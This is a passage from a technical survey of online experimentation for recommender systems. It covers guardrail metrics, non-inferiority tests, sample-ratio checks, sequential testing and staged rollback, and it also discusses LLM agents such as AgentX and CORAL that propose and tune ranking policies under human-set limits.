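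The evidence for the journal also comes only from the fast loop. In six runs of 70 ideas each, agents with the full history reached a prediction error 0.84 standard deviations below the average for all the versions tested, while agents with no history were 1.05 above it. This shows that a record of past trials helps an agent lower the offline error, but it does not test whether live results steer the agent away from misleading proxies. Only candidates with promising scores go live, so the journal can reveal a proxy that overrates bad candidates but not one that underrates good ones.

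### Long experiments, holdbacks and reverse experiments

Forecasts need to be checked against real long-term outcomes, which companies can measure in three main ways. They can run an ordinary experiment for months, or release the new policy but keep a holdback group on the old one. They can also run a reverse experiment, which returns some users to the old policy after everyone has had the new one.

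| Design | What it identifies | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Long experiment | The total effect of one policy on users in the test | Ties up traffic and delays the release |
| Holdback group | The lasting effect of one release, or of many together | Someone must maintain the old policy, and a small group gives imprecise results |
| Reverse experiment | At first, the effect of removing the policy from users accustomed to it | Disrupts users, and the lasting effect takes months to appear |

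A company can start a reverse experiment at any time after release, but the early results can have the wrong sign. In the advertising example, users who go back to the old policy click 90 times, while those who stay on the new one click 97.2 times. The new policy seems to raise clicks by 8%, although its long-term effect is to lower them by 2.8%. The returned users still ignore advertisements because of what they learned earlier, and the comparison becomes accurate only as they lose that habit.

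A holdback avoids this problem because its members never had the new policy. It also lets the company release the policy to almost everyone at once. But the estimate is less precise, because comparing 1% of users with the other 99% gives a standard error about five times as large as an even split would. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes a holdback group at Facebook that saw none of the changes under test. Comparing such a group with everyone else cannot show which change helped, especially when engineers keep adjusting the policies or when the algorithm keeps learning from new data.

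None of the three designs measures how creators respond to the new ranking if all users see posts from the same pool. Holdback users keep the old ranking but see the posts that creators now make for the new one. Comparing separate markets, such as countries with their own creators, would capture this response, but there are few such markets and they differ in many other ways.

Sigerson and colleagues consider even a few long experiments valuable for testing a surrogate index. Building an index entirely from experiments takes many more, at least as many as the index has components. Teams usually reserve long holdbacks for their most important launches, and Meta likewise ran its one-month follow-up only on a GEARS policy that had passed its filters. Also following some randomly chosen rejected candidates would show how often the short test leads teams to discard a policy like YouTube's demotion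 of trashy videos, which looked harmful for the first three weeks.

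## Guardrail metrics and the launch decision in a live experiment

Few candidate policies get a long experiment or a holdback group. Most live tests end after a few weeks with dozens of results, which the company must use to decide whether to launch. A common mistake is to treat a guardrail metric as safe because the experiment found no significant fall in it.

### "Not significantly worse" and "safe"

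A non-significant result can mean that the policy does no harm or that the experiment was too small to detect the harm. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns researchers against claiming that two methods perform equally well because the difference between them is not significant. The looser of the two GEARS guardrail rules has this weakness because a harmful policy is more likely to pass it when the data are imprecise. An automated search makes the problem worse if it divides the same traffic among more candidates, because each candidate is then tested on less traffic.

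Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, contrasts finding no evidence of harm with finding evidence of no harm. A non-inferiority test requires evidence of no harm beyond a stated limit. Engineers choose a margin $m$, the largest loss they will accept, and pass the policy only if the lower end of the confidence interval is above $-m$:

$$\hat\delta - 1.96\,\text{SE} > -m$$

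Here $\hat\delta$ is the estimated change in the guardrail metric. In the published GEARS session, the estimate was −0.026% (±0.034), so the lower end of the interval was −0.060%. The policy fails if $m$ is 0.05% and passes if $m$ is 0.10%. Failing means that the experiment has not ruled out a loss greater than 0.05%, which does not show that the policy is harmful.

A policy whose true loss equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the experiment's size. Imprecise data now count against the candidate. At the session's precision, a policy with no effect on the guardrail would pass about 82% of the time with a margin of 0.05%, and almost always with a margin of 0.10%.

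A policy can also pass this test and be significantly worse than the current one. With four times as many users and the same estimate, the interval for sessions would run from −0.043% to −0.009%. The policy would pass a test with a 0.05% margin, although it almost certainly does some harm. The launch decision depends on whether the company really meant to accept a loss of that size.

### Choosing the margin

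The margin should reflect how much harm a loss would do, and engineers need to set it before they see the results. Otherwise they can always find a margin that lets a favoured policy pass. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of automated decision models, instead set its margin at two percentage points of accuracy, the smallest difference it could detect with 2,000 test items. It advises using a smaller margin where errors do more harm. A margin based only on precision would permit larger losses in smaller experiments.

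Small losses also add up. If a company launches 50 policies a year and each lowers return visits by 0.05%, return visits fall by about 2.5% over the year. Most launches would do less harm than the margin allows, but a search that gains clicks at the expense of return visits may favour policies that lose close to the full margin. Limiting the yearly loss to 0.5% would require a margin of 0.01% per launch, which would take 25 times as many users to test as a margin of 0.05%. A holdback group can check the total loss with fewer users.

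The team that proposes a policy benefits from a wide margin, but another team may bear the loss. Airbnb built its guardrail system to address this problem. According to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), the system sends a change to the affected teams for review if a metric falls by more than a threshold $t$. The standard error must also be below a set fraction of $t$, such as 0.8. For sensitive metrics, such as revenue, any statistically significant fall triggers a review. The system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and the reviews stopped about five of them.

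The threshold applies to the estimate, so a policy with a true loss of exactly $t$ avoids review about half the time, although a statistically significant fall in a sensitive metric also triggers review. A non-inferiority test with the same margin would pass that policy only 2.5% of the time. But the test would need about five times as many users to pass harmless policies 80% of the time, assuming Airbnb's standard error was at the limit of $0.8t$. A review is also less serious than a rejection, which makes the looser rule easier to defend.

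Airbnb could set a higher threshold for experiments that covered fewer users, so that those experiments did not have to run much longer. This makes sense if the change will reach only those users, since the harm to the whole service is smaller. It is harder to justify if the company later releases the change to everyone.

At Spotify, experimenters choose the non-inferiority margins. Schultzberg reports that new teams often start by checking only for significant harm, but that almost all use non-inferiority tests within a year. He thinks the main benefit is that teams have to state how much of one metric they would give up for another.

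### Spotify's decision rule

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify combines the results. A change should launch only if it meets all four conditions:

| Type of metric | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Minutes of music played | At least one is significantly better |
| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | Every one passes its non-inferiority test |
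| Deterioration | Share of users with a crash, plus all success and guardrail metrics | None is significantly worse |
| Quality | Numbers of users in the two groups | No test finds a fault in the experiment |

A useless policy has several chances to appear to improve a success metric, so Spotify applies the Bonferroni correction and tests each of its $S$ success metrics at $\alpha/S$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate. Guardrails don't need this correction because a policy must pass all of them. A policy that harms podcast listening by the full margin passes the podcast test with probability at most $\alpha$, and adding other guardrails can't increase its chance of passing them all.

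Those extra chances are a problem for good policies. Suppose each test gives a harmless policy an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. If the results are independent, the policy passes five guardrails 33% of the time and ten guardrails 11% of the time. The remedy is to give each test more power. If the company is willing to miss a share $\beta$ of good policies and has $G$ guardrails, Schultzberg and colleagues design every success and guardrail test to miss at most

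$$\beta^* = \frac{\beta}{G+1}$$

The extra one covers the success metrics. With five guardrails and $\beta$ at 20%, each test may miss 3.3%, so it needs 96.7% power. The number of users in each group is then

$$n = \frac{2\,c^2\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta^*})^2}{m^2}$$

where $c$ is the metric's standard deviation divided by its average, and each $z$ is a point on the standard normal distribution. Take $c = 1$, $\alpha = 2.5\%$ and $m = 0.10\%$, with one success metric that the team expects to rise by 0.10%:

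| Metrics | Power of each test | Users in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One guardrail alone | 80% | 15.7 million |
| One success metric and five guardrails | 96.7% | 28.8 million |
| One success metric and ten guardrails | 98.2% | 32.9 million |

Going from one guardrail to a full set of metrics roughly doubles the required sample size, while halving the margin quadruples it. The margin therefore affects the sample size more than the number of guardrails does.

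The deterioration and quality tests also stop some good policies by false alarm. If their combined false-alarm rate is $\alpha_-$, the company divides it among all of these tests and reduces the allowance for the others:

$$\beta^* = \frac{\beta - \alpha_-}{(1-\alpha_-)(G+1)}$$

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the required power in the example rises from 96.7% to 96.8%. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* describes the adjustment as negligible at such rates.

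Schultzberg and colleagues simulated experiments with five success metrics and five guardrail metrics. They accepted a 5% false-positive rate and aimed to launch 80% of good policies. When the metrics were independent, the rule launched 26% of good policies without any correction, 32% when the false-positive rate was divided among all the metrics, and 86% with the full method. The full method launched 4.2% of policies that had no effect, which is within the 5% limit.

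These guarantees cover one policy chosen before the experiment. Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, point out that choosing among several candidates requires confidence bounds that hold for all of them at once. If 300 candidates each harmed a guardrail by exactly the margin, seven or eight would pass that guardrail's test on average, and a search could then pick the one of these with the largest gain in clicks.

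The crash rate in Spotify's example is also less protected than podcast listening, because it only has to be "not significantly worse". Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that passing this test is not evidence of safety, but they accept it because it needs no margin and still detects large problems.

Guardrails lead to rollbacks in 42% of Spotify's experiments, according to Schultzberg. Judging how much harm they prevent would also require knowing what share of those rollbacks were due to false alarms.

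### Vetoes and weighted sums

Spotify's guardrails are vetoes, since no gain in music listening can make up for failing the podcast test. The alternative is to combine all the metrics into one score. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe a language-model agent at Kuaishou that compares versions of a ranking policy this way:

$$U = \sum_{\text{core}} w_j\,\Delta_j - \lambda \sum_{\text{guardrails}} w_k \max(0, -\Delta_k)$$

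Each $\Delta$ is the measured change in a metric, multiplied by a confidence weight between 0 and 1, and each $w$ is the metric's importance. The penalty $\lambda$ applies only when a guardrail falls. With invented results and every $w$ set to 1, the scores are:

| Candidate | Core metric | Guardrail | Score, $\lambda = 2$ | Score, $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0% | −0.5% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
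| B | +0.8% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | +4.0% | −1.0% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Raising the penalty from 2 to 3 puts the harmless candidate B ahead of A but not ahead of C, which does the most harm. A large enough gain can outweigh any fixed penalty. This is risky in an automated search, because a very large gain is sometimes a sign that the search has exploited the metric.

The confidence weights can also understate harm. If a guardrail falls by 1% but its confidence weight is 0.2, the formula counts the fall as 0.2%. The formula therefore penalises uncertain harm only lightly, which repeats the error of reading "not significant" as "safe". A more cautious formula would base the penalty on the lower end of the interval.

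Jiang and colleagues enforce guardrails as hard constraints when their agent chooses which strategy to test, before any live results exist. In deployment, the agent raised the value of shopping-cart orders by 4.829% and improved every guardrail metric, so the guardrail penalty did not affect that result.

A weighted sum of metrics is reasonable when a company knows how much one is worth in terms of another, as with advertising revenue and the cost of serving a page. Vetoing a launch over serving cost could mean giving up a large profit to avoid a trivial expense. A veto makes more sense for crashes, legal limits, and guardrails that stand in for harm nobody can price, such as a loss of users' trust.

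### Checking the experiment before reading it

Confidence intervals are valid only if the two groups are comparable. A sample-ratio mismatch is a difference between the planned and recorded split of users that is too large to be chance. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from the project behind a tool for detecting the problem, gives a real test that should have split its users equally but recorded 9,463 in the control group and 7,681 in the treatment. The expected number in each is 8,572. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences from the expected numbers, each divided by the expected number:

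$$\chi^2 = \frac{(9463-8572)^2}{8572} + \frac{(7681-8572)^2}{8572} \approx 185$$

Microsoft flags an experiment when the p-value is below 0.0005, which for two groups means a statistic above about 12.1. A value of 185 is far larger than chance would plausibly produce.

The treatment page took about five seconds longer to load, which affected the tracking. Among recorded users, the treatment seemed to raise the share who completed the desired action by 1.2%, but this result is unusable because 1,782 users were missing from the data. If they had all arrived, the treatment's effect on that share could have been anywhere from an 18% drop to a more than eightfold rise, depending on how many of them completed the action.

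A small mismatch matters in a large experiment. Suppose the treatment group should have 28.8 million users but 0.1% of them are missing. If the missing users are twice as active as average, the group's average activity falls by about 0.1%, which equals the whole margin in the earlier example. The chi-squared statistic would be about 14.4, just high enough for Microsoft's check to flag the mismatch.

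Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* reports that about 6% of Microsoft's tests have a mismatch, and the company's platform hides the results until a test passes the check. When the MSN website tested a larger set of rotating images, some people used it so much that a filter mistook them for bots and removed them, which made the change seem to reduce engagement. After the team fixed this, the result became a significant gain.

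Logging faults often cause a mismatch between the planned and observed split of users. A faster page may record more of its visitors, and if only the treatment redirects people to another page, the logs may miss those whose redirect fails. Analysts can also create a mismatch by counting only people who saw a new button, if the control group has no equivalent record of who would have seen it. Comparing the split within each browser or device often helps locate the fault. The ordinary chi-squared test is valid for only one look at the data, but *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides a version that allows repeated checks.

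An experiment can be faulty even when its groups have equal numbers of users, for example if the treatment records every click twice. *AgentX* describes another fault, in which an agent writes a correct scoring rule but fails to connect it to the live system, so the rule has no effect. The candidate would usually pass every guardrail because both groups saw the same feed. It would probably fail on its success metric, and engineers might then discard a good idea without having tested it.

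### When the groups affect each other

An A/B test assumes that one group's policy does not change the other group's results. This often fails when the groups share a limited resource. Suppose an advertiser spends its full budget of $100 a day, half of it on each group. A candidate policy that shows the advertiser's posts earlier uses $60 in the treatment group, leaving $40 for the control. The experiment shows 50% more revenue from the treatment group than from the control, but after full release the advertiser still spends $100. Limited stock in an online shop creates the same bias.

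An experiment can hide harm from a candidate policy because both groups' clicks usually train the same ranking model. If the candidate shows only popular posts, the model learns little about new posts from the treatment group, but it still learns about them from the control group. The harm appears only after everyone gets the candidate. Training a separate model for each group prevents this, but each model then has less data than it would after full release.

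More users do not help, because they only make the interval narrower around the wrong value. Companies can instead change what they randomise. A cluster design gives everyone in a city, or another closely connected group, the same policy. People in a cluster tend to behave alike, so each extra person adds less information. With $k$ users in each cluster and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the experiment needs more users by a factor of

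$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

With clusters of 10,000 people and a correlation of only 0.001, the required sample is about 11 times as large, so the experiment with five guardrails would need about 317 million users in each group instead of 28.8 million. Some interference also remains if advertisers or creators reach people in several clusters.

A switchback design gives the whole market one policy at a time and switches between policies at random. Two weeks of hourly periods provide 336 observations, regardless of how many people use the service. If the metric varies by 10% from hour to hour, after adjustment for the time of day, the 95% interval is about ±2.1 percentage points. With a margin of 0.10%, the experiment would have to run for about 36 years to give a harmless policy an 80% chance of passing. A switchback can detect a large effect on a marketplace but not the tiny guardrail losses that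 an ordinary A/B test can measure.

Effects can also carry over from one period to the next. Shekhar and Howard recommend a switchback experiment for their advertising price floors, but they note that higher floors in early auctions can use up budgets and reduce later bids. If budgets reset every day, each period should probably last a whole day, which leaves only 14 observations in two weeks. Switching also gives users little time to form new habits, so it cannot replace the long experiments needed to measure user learning.

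Kim and colleagues try to allow for interference when they choose a policy. Their example is a ride-hailing company that pays drivers to serve selected zones, which can draw drivers away from neighbouring zones where people already wait longest. They estimate a plan's effect on those neighbouring zones, then subtract a bound on the bias and a margin for sampling error. The plan passes only if the result is above the negative of the acceptable loss.

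In simulations based on New York trips, 0.06% of the plans chosen by this method breached the guardrail, compared with 16% of those chosen by a rule that used only the estimates. The method kept the current policy in about a quarter of the runs. Its protection depends on knowing which zones affect each other, and Kim and colleagues warn that the protection may not hold if the model leaves out spillovers.

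### AgentX's gate at Kuaishou

*AgentX* builds many of these checks into its agents' instructions and software. A person must create each live experiment. An agent then looks for traffic that no other test is using and may change only parameters on an approved list. A monitoring agent reads the results but cannot alter the experiment. It uses live figures only to spot faults and judges the results on daily data up to the previous day.

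The system described in *AgentX* decides whether to keep a candidate, discard it or extend its test. It requires a significant gain of a minimum size and sets a minimum and maximum number of days for each test, but the paper does not give either limit. A minimum duration prevents a decision based on one lucky day. Extending a test because it just missed significance raises the chance of a false positive, unless the company uses a sequential test designed for repeated looks.

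Some experiments run on both the Kuaishou app and a sister app, Kuaishou Nebula. Under the monitoring instructions, a guardrail breach on either app blocks the candidate. This prevents a gain on one app from hiding harm on the other, but doubles the number of tests that a good policy must pass. If a harmless policy has a 96.7% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it passes them all about 84% of the time on one app and 71% of the time on two.

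The main text of *AgentX* describes a less strict rule. The rule combines several business goals into one estimate of long-term value, so a fall in one guardrail metric does not automatically block a candidate. Severe harm still blocks it, but human reviewers consider cases of moderate harm and may approve the candidate if its gain is large enough. The two descriptions agree if the monitoring agent counts only severe harm as a breach, but *AgentX* does not define "breach" that way. It also does not specify whether the thresholds apply to the estimates or to the lower ends of their intervals.

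Over three weeks, the agents produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review and 100 reached live tests. Ten qualified for full release. Eight were for the main feed and raised time in the app by a combined 0.561%. The other two were for local services and added over 100 million yuan in annual revenue. If about 90 of the 100 tested candidates had no real benefit and each had a 2.5% chance of a false positive, about two would look successful by chance. The minimum-gain requirement should reduce that number. If the 0.561% is a sum of separate estimates, it is probably too high because of the winner's curse.

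Competition already limited which experiments could run. Of the 268 rejected ideas, 65% needed a parameter that another experiment was using or that the company had otherwise reserved. Making tests larger or longer for the guardrails would increase this competition.

In one local-services test, an agent raised the priority of certain advertisements, and revenue rose by 4.7% in a large group of users. If advertisers had fixed budgets that covered both this group and the control group, some of the increase may have been money they would otherwise have spent on the control group. A test that assigned each advertiser, with its own budget, to only one group could check this.

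Another candidate shows how the gate can improve an idea. The agents first boosted videos that people were likely to share, save or replay. User watch time rose by 0.021%, not a statistically reliable change, while the number of active devices fell by 0.023%. The agents then gave credit only to videos above a quality threshold and varied the boost according to how active each user was. In a second test, user watch time rose by 0.071% and the number of videos shown by 0.118%. *AgentX* describes the guardrails as stable but gives no intervals for them, so the test may have ruled out serious harm or may only have failed to detect it.

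## Staged release, continuous monitoring and reversal

A candidate policy that passes its live experiment usually reaches the public in stages. The company might give it to 1% of users, then 10%, then 50% and finally everyone, with a chance to stop at each step. A bad policy harms few people at the first stage, but a comparison with so few people can detect only large harms.

### What each stage can detect

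Take a service with $N$ = 100 million users, and suppose the company compares those on the new policy with everyone still on the old one. If a share $p$ of users have the new policy, a single test with a 2.5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting a loss of

$$2.8 \times \frac{c}{\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

where $c$ is the metric's standard deviation divided by its average. With $c = 1$ for return visits, and 1% of users normally having a crash, the smallest visible harms are:

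| Share on the new policy | Users exposed | Fall in return visits | Relative rise in users with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 0.28% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 10 million | 0.093% | 0.93% |
| 50% | 50 million | 0.056% | 0.56% |

A bug that doubles the crash rate shows up after about 1,000 users, so the company can detect it almost at once in the first stage. A 0.10% loss in return visits, the guardrail margin in earlier examples, is too small to detect at that stage. At full release, the company has no comparison group unless it keeps a holdback group.

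*SQR* (2018), which describes LinkedIn's approach, treats the early stages as a way to limit risk and leaves the launch decision to the stage with the most statistical power. It reports that the most common mistake is staying at 5% of users because no result is significant yet. At 5%, the comparison needs about 5.3 times as many users as an even split to reach the same precision. *SQR* also counts a change as less risky if it affects few users, such as those on an old version of the app. The total harm is smaller in that case, but the affected users may still be badly harmed.

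### Why daily checks raise false alarms

Engineers want to stop a harmful release quickly, so they look at the results every day. An ordinary 95% interval allows for one look at a planned time, and each extra look gives noise another chance to cross the line. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance of at least one significant difference between two equally good treatments when analysts test at the 5% level each time:

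| Looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% |

When there is no real effect, testing accumulating data ten times at the 5% significance level gives a "nearly 20%" chance of at least one false alarm. The statistician Klim McPherson published this figure in 1974, and the quoted wording comes from the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Ten independent tests would give a 40% chance, but the chance is lower here because each test includes all the earlier data. About half of the false alarms point towards harm, so a company that checked a release with no real effect on ten days would withdraw it roughly one time in ten.

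Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference* that someone who keeps collecting data until a result is significant will always get one eventually, even if there is no real effect.

### Always-valid inference

An always-valid test controls the error rate whenever the engineers choose to stop. If $T$ is the moment they stop and $p_T$ the p-value at that moment, then for a policy with no effect

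$$P(p_T \le \alpha) \le \alpha$$

however they picked $T$. One such test is the mixture sequential probability ratio test, which Johari and colleagues adapted for a commercial A/B testing platform. It compares how well the data fit two assumptions: that the policy has no effect, and that its effect comes from a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation $\tau$. With $\hat\delta$ as the estimated effect and $V$ as its squared standard error, the ratio is

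$$\Lambda = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V+\tau^2}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\tau^2\,\hat\delta^2}{2V(V+\tau^2)}\right)$$

The alarm goes off when $\Lambda$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. If the policy has no effect, $\Lambda$ averages 1 at every point in the test, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

The effects that the test has not ruled out form an interval. A series of such intervals is called a confidence sequence, and with 95% probability every one of them contains the true effect:

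$$\hat\delta \pm \sqrt{\frac{V(V+\tau^2)}{\tau^2}\left[2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{V+\tau^2}{V}\right]}$$

In an invented release, each day brings a new batch of users, whom the company measures once. The standard error is 0.10% after the first day and shrinks with the square root of the number of days, and $\tau$ is also 0.10%. All figures except $\Lambda$ are percentages:

| Day | Ordinary interval | Always-valid interval | Harmless policy | $\Lambda$ | Harmful policy | $\Lambda$ |
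|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.196 | ±0.366 | −0.21 | 2.1 | −0.10 | 0.9 |
| 2 | ±0.139 | ±0.231 | −0.12 | 1.5 | −0.15 | 2.6 |
| 3 | ±0.113 | ±0.181 | −0.05 | 0.7 | −0.17 | 12.9 |
| 4 | ±0.098 | ±0.154 | −0.03 | 0.5 | −0.16 | 26.9 |

An engineer who relied on the ordinary interval would have withdrawn the harmless policy on the first day. With the always-valid test, the engineer would have kept that policy running and detected the harmful one on day 4, two days later than with the ordinary interval. From day 4 to day 14, the always-valid interval is about 55% wider than the ordinary one.

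Johari and colleagues compared sequential tests with ordinary fixed-length tests on more than 40,000 past experiments. The sequential test sometimes finished sooner than an ordinary test of exactly the right length, but it could also need two to three times as many users. When the ordinary test's length was based on a guess at the effect that was wrong by 30% or 50%, the sequential test was typically much shorter. The second comparison is more relevant to monitoring a release, because nobody knows beforehand how bad an unexpected harm will be.

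Netflix applied the idea to software releases through canary testing, which gives a new version to a small random group and compares that group with users on the old version. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) uses confidence sequences that cover the whole distribution of a metric, because an average can hide a serious fault. For example, if a few users with slow connections wait much longer for a video to start, the mean may barely change. The test stops when it finds a difference or rules out any difference larger than a tolerance the developer sets. Without the second rule, a test of a harmless release might never end.

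One Netflix release made videos slower to start, and the sequential test detected this after about 65 seconds. Another had a bug that stopped playback on several kinds of device, which the test detected in 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. They also simulated 100 comparisons of identical versions, testing after every new pair of observations. Two ordinary tests produced 64 and 57 false alarms, while the sequential test produced none.

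These speeds apply to faults that affect many people straight away. Any method will take days to detect that a ranking policy lowers return visits by 0.1%, because it takes time to see whether people return.

### Group-sequential plans

If the company knows in advance how many times it will look at the results, it can use a less strict correction. For ten equally spaced looks, Pocock's method requires a p-value below 0.0106 each time, which brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. The interval is then ±2.56 standard errors, wider than the ordinary ±1.96 but narrower than the roughly ±3.04 of the always-valid test in the example. Other plans, such as the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, require very strong evidence at first and less later. This makes an early alarm hard to trigger but leaves the final test almost as sensitive as an ordinary one, which suits a launch decision better than a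 search for severe bugs.

Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* compared sequential tests in simulations with 14 to 56 looks at the data, a target false-positive rate of 5% and a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Group-sequential tests detected the effect 89 to 93% of the time, and always-valid tests 67 to 75%. Group-sequential tests needed a correct estimate of the final sample size. When the experiment ended with fewer users than planned, they detected the effect only 71 to 83% of the time. When it ran past the planned size, their false-positive rate rose to 7 or 8%. According to Spotify's *Experimentation RFP*, group-sequential plans add a few per cent to the maximum sample, while always-valid methods can need 50% more.

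The always-valid interval is wide partly because it stays valid forever, which a two-week release doesn't require. In *Confidence Horizons*, Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) construct intervals that allow continuous checking between a chosen start and end. Depending on the shape the analyst picks, these intervals are continuous versions of the Pocock or O'Brien–Fleming plan. A company could reasonably use them for each stage of a release and keep always-valid tests for alarms with no end date, which is the use Spotify's *What is Always-Valid Inference?* recommends for those tests.

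### Measuring the same users every day

Both kinds of sequential test can fail if new data keep arriving for users already in the sample. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)* (2023) calls this the "peeking problem 2.0". A metric such as "average daily listening so far" changes for each person every day, so successive analyses estimate different quantities. In Spotify's simulations of this problem, standard group-sequential tests produced too many false alarms, and the false alarm rate rose with the number of measurements per person.

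Staged release also distorts the measured effect of a policy. Suppose a policy raises activity by 1% on a user's first day and lowers it by 0.5% on every later day. When the company expands the policy from 1% of users to 10%, nine-tenths of the users on it are in their first day. The measured effect jumps from −0.5% to +0.85%, then falls back the next day. An engineer might mistake the jump for evidence that the earlier loss was noise.

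The remedy is to measure everyone over the same period after first exposure, such as days 1 to 3, and leave out people who have not completed that period. This delays the first result by three days, so it works better for measuring return visits than for detecting crashes.

### An automatic reversal rule

A reversal rule should be complete before the release starts. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of language-model agents that run computer networks and services, lists the parts: the guardrails, the data that reveal a breach, the action to take and the time allowed for it. For a ranking policy, the rule might look like this:

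| | Crashes | Return visits |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Every minute | Daily, over each user's first three days |
| Reverse if | The always-valid interval is entirely above zero | The group-sequential interval is entirely below zero |
| Widen only if | No alarm, and data are arriving normally | The lower end is above −0.10% |
| Action | Restore the old policy for everyone | Restore the old policy for everyone |
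| Time allowed | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| If data stop arriving | Reverse after 10 minutes | Stop widening and call an engineer |

If the result for return visits meets neither boundary by the end of a stage, people have to decide what to do next. An interval from −0.08% to −0.02% meets both boundaries. In that case, reversal should take priority unless the company has agreed in advance to accept a small loss in return for another gain.

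The comparison lengths and reversal margins in such tables are often set by habit. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) instead treats both as variables to test. It also warns that user behaviour may be changing during the comparison. Using a control group that runs at the same time, rather than last week's figures, removes much of this problem because the change reaches both groups.

The reversal process also needs testing, for example by deliberately releasing a harmless fault and timing the response. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. Some systems are designed to reverse faster. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes a way to withdraw an input from a ranking model gradually, with limits on the speed and extent of the change. Operators can restore the input at any point without retraining the model.

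Restoring the old settings does not immediately undo a policy's effects on users. People who learned to ignore advertisements under the withdrawn policy will keep ignoring them for a while, as Google found. The ranking model may also have trained on clicks that the bad policy produced, so engineers may need to reload an earlier copy. The company should keep following the exposed users in their original groups to see whether they recover, and leave them out of the next test until they do. If the harm was serious, such as a feed that showed people dangerous posts, some users may also need a correction or an apology.

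### False, late and missed reversals

A stricter boundary causes fewer false reversals but lets real harm continue for longer. In the invented release above, suppose the company cuts the test's error rate from 5% to 1%. If data arrive evenly through the day, the typical times to an alarm are:

| True loss | 5% error rate | 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 hours | 9 hours |
| 0.10% | 9 days | 13 days |

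The extra caution hardly delays the response to a large harm, but it lets a small one continue for four more days. With five independent guardrails, each with a 2.5% chance of a false reversal, a harmless release has about a 12% chance of being withdrawn. A company with 50 such releases a year would wrongly withdraw about six. Lindon and colleagues note that false alarms reduce developers' trust in the test and lead them to look for faults that do not exist. In an automated search, a false reversal also makes the system record a good idea as a failure, and it may then avoid similar ones.

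For crashes, a false reversal usually does less harm than a late one, so a company can use a sensitive alarm. For small changes in return visits, a stricter boundary is often better, since a few more days of a 0.10% loss do little damage.

An early result can be accurate and still mislead, because a policy might bring purchases forward without increasing their number, or even while reducing it. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, point out that which policy is better may depend on how long one waits. Their method continuously estimates the difference in revenue so far between policies, and they advise against using it to declare a winner early.

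Other harms develop too slowly to show up during any release window. The invented fatigue policy from the discussion of long-term effects still looks beneficial on day 14, when a two-week release would end, and becomes harmful only after day 30. A holdback group of 1% of the 100 million users would make it possible to detect the loss reliably once it reached 0.28%, around day 66. Any automatic rule that covered only the release would have expired by then.

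### CORAL: an optimiser that keeps acting

So far, the policy has stayed the same after release. At Meta, Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, describe a system in which a language model changes a live recommender every three days. They argue that the best settings move as content, users and other models change, so fixed settings gradually fall behind. In cycle $t$, the aim is to choose the settings $s$ that solve

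$$\max_s J_t(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_t(s) \le B$$

where $J_t$ is engagement, $c_t$ the cost of running the service and $B$ the budget. The operator can also turn this round and minimise cost while holding engagement steady.

In each cycle, software first summarises how every part of the recommender is performing and retrieves the last three cycles from memory, including the settings, the language model's assessments and the measured results. The language model then reviews its previous change and proposes new adjustments within set ranges. If the proposal would exceed the budget, a numerical optimiser finds the closest one within budget. Finally, the system applies the settings to live users. Each cycle needs only a handful of calls to the language model, so a deployment costs tens of dollars in model use.

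On a video service, CORAL set how many candidate videos each source could supply. Meta tested the settings from three rounds in A/B experiments. The first brought a small gain in watch time but no significant change in sessions. In the second, the model shifted the candidate budget too aggressively and the gain disappeared. The third, which followed several more cycles, raised sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% at no extra serving cost. Using separate settings for each user group raised sessions by 0.23% among new users with little history.

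On another service, CORAL chose how much computing power to spend on each segment of users. The first round saved millions of dollars a year, and the second increased those savings by 44% with engagement "statistically unchanged". Azhar and colleagues give no intervals, so readers cannot tell how large a loss of engagement the test could have missed. They conclude that CORAL's decisions improve as it iterates, but the evidence for that is limited, especially without a comparison to an agent that had no memory. CORAL ran for only two rounds on this service and three on the other, where the second round was a step back.

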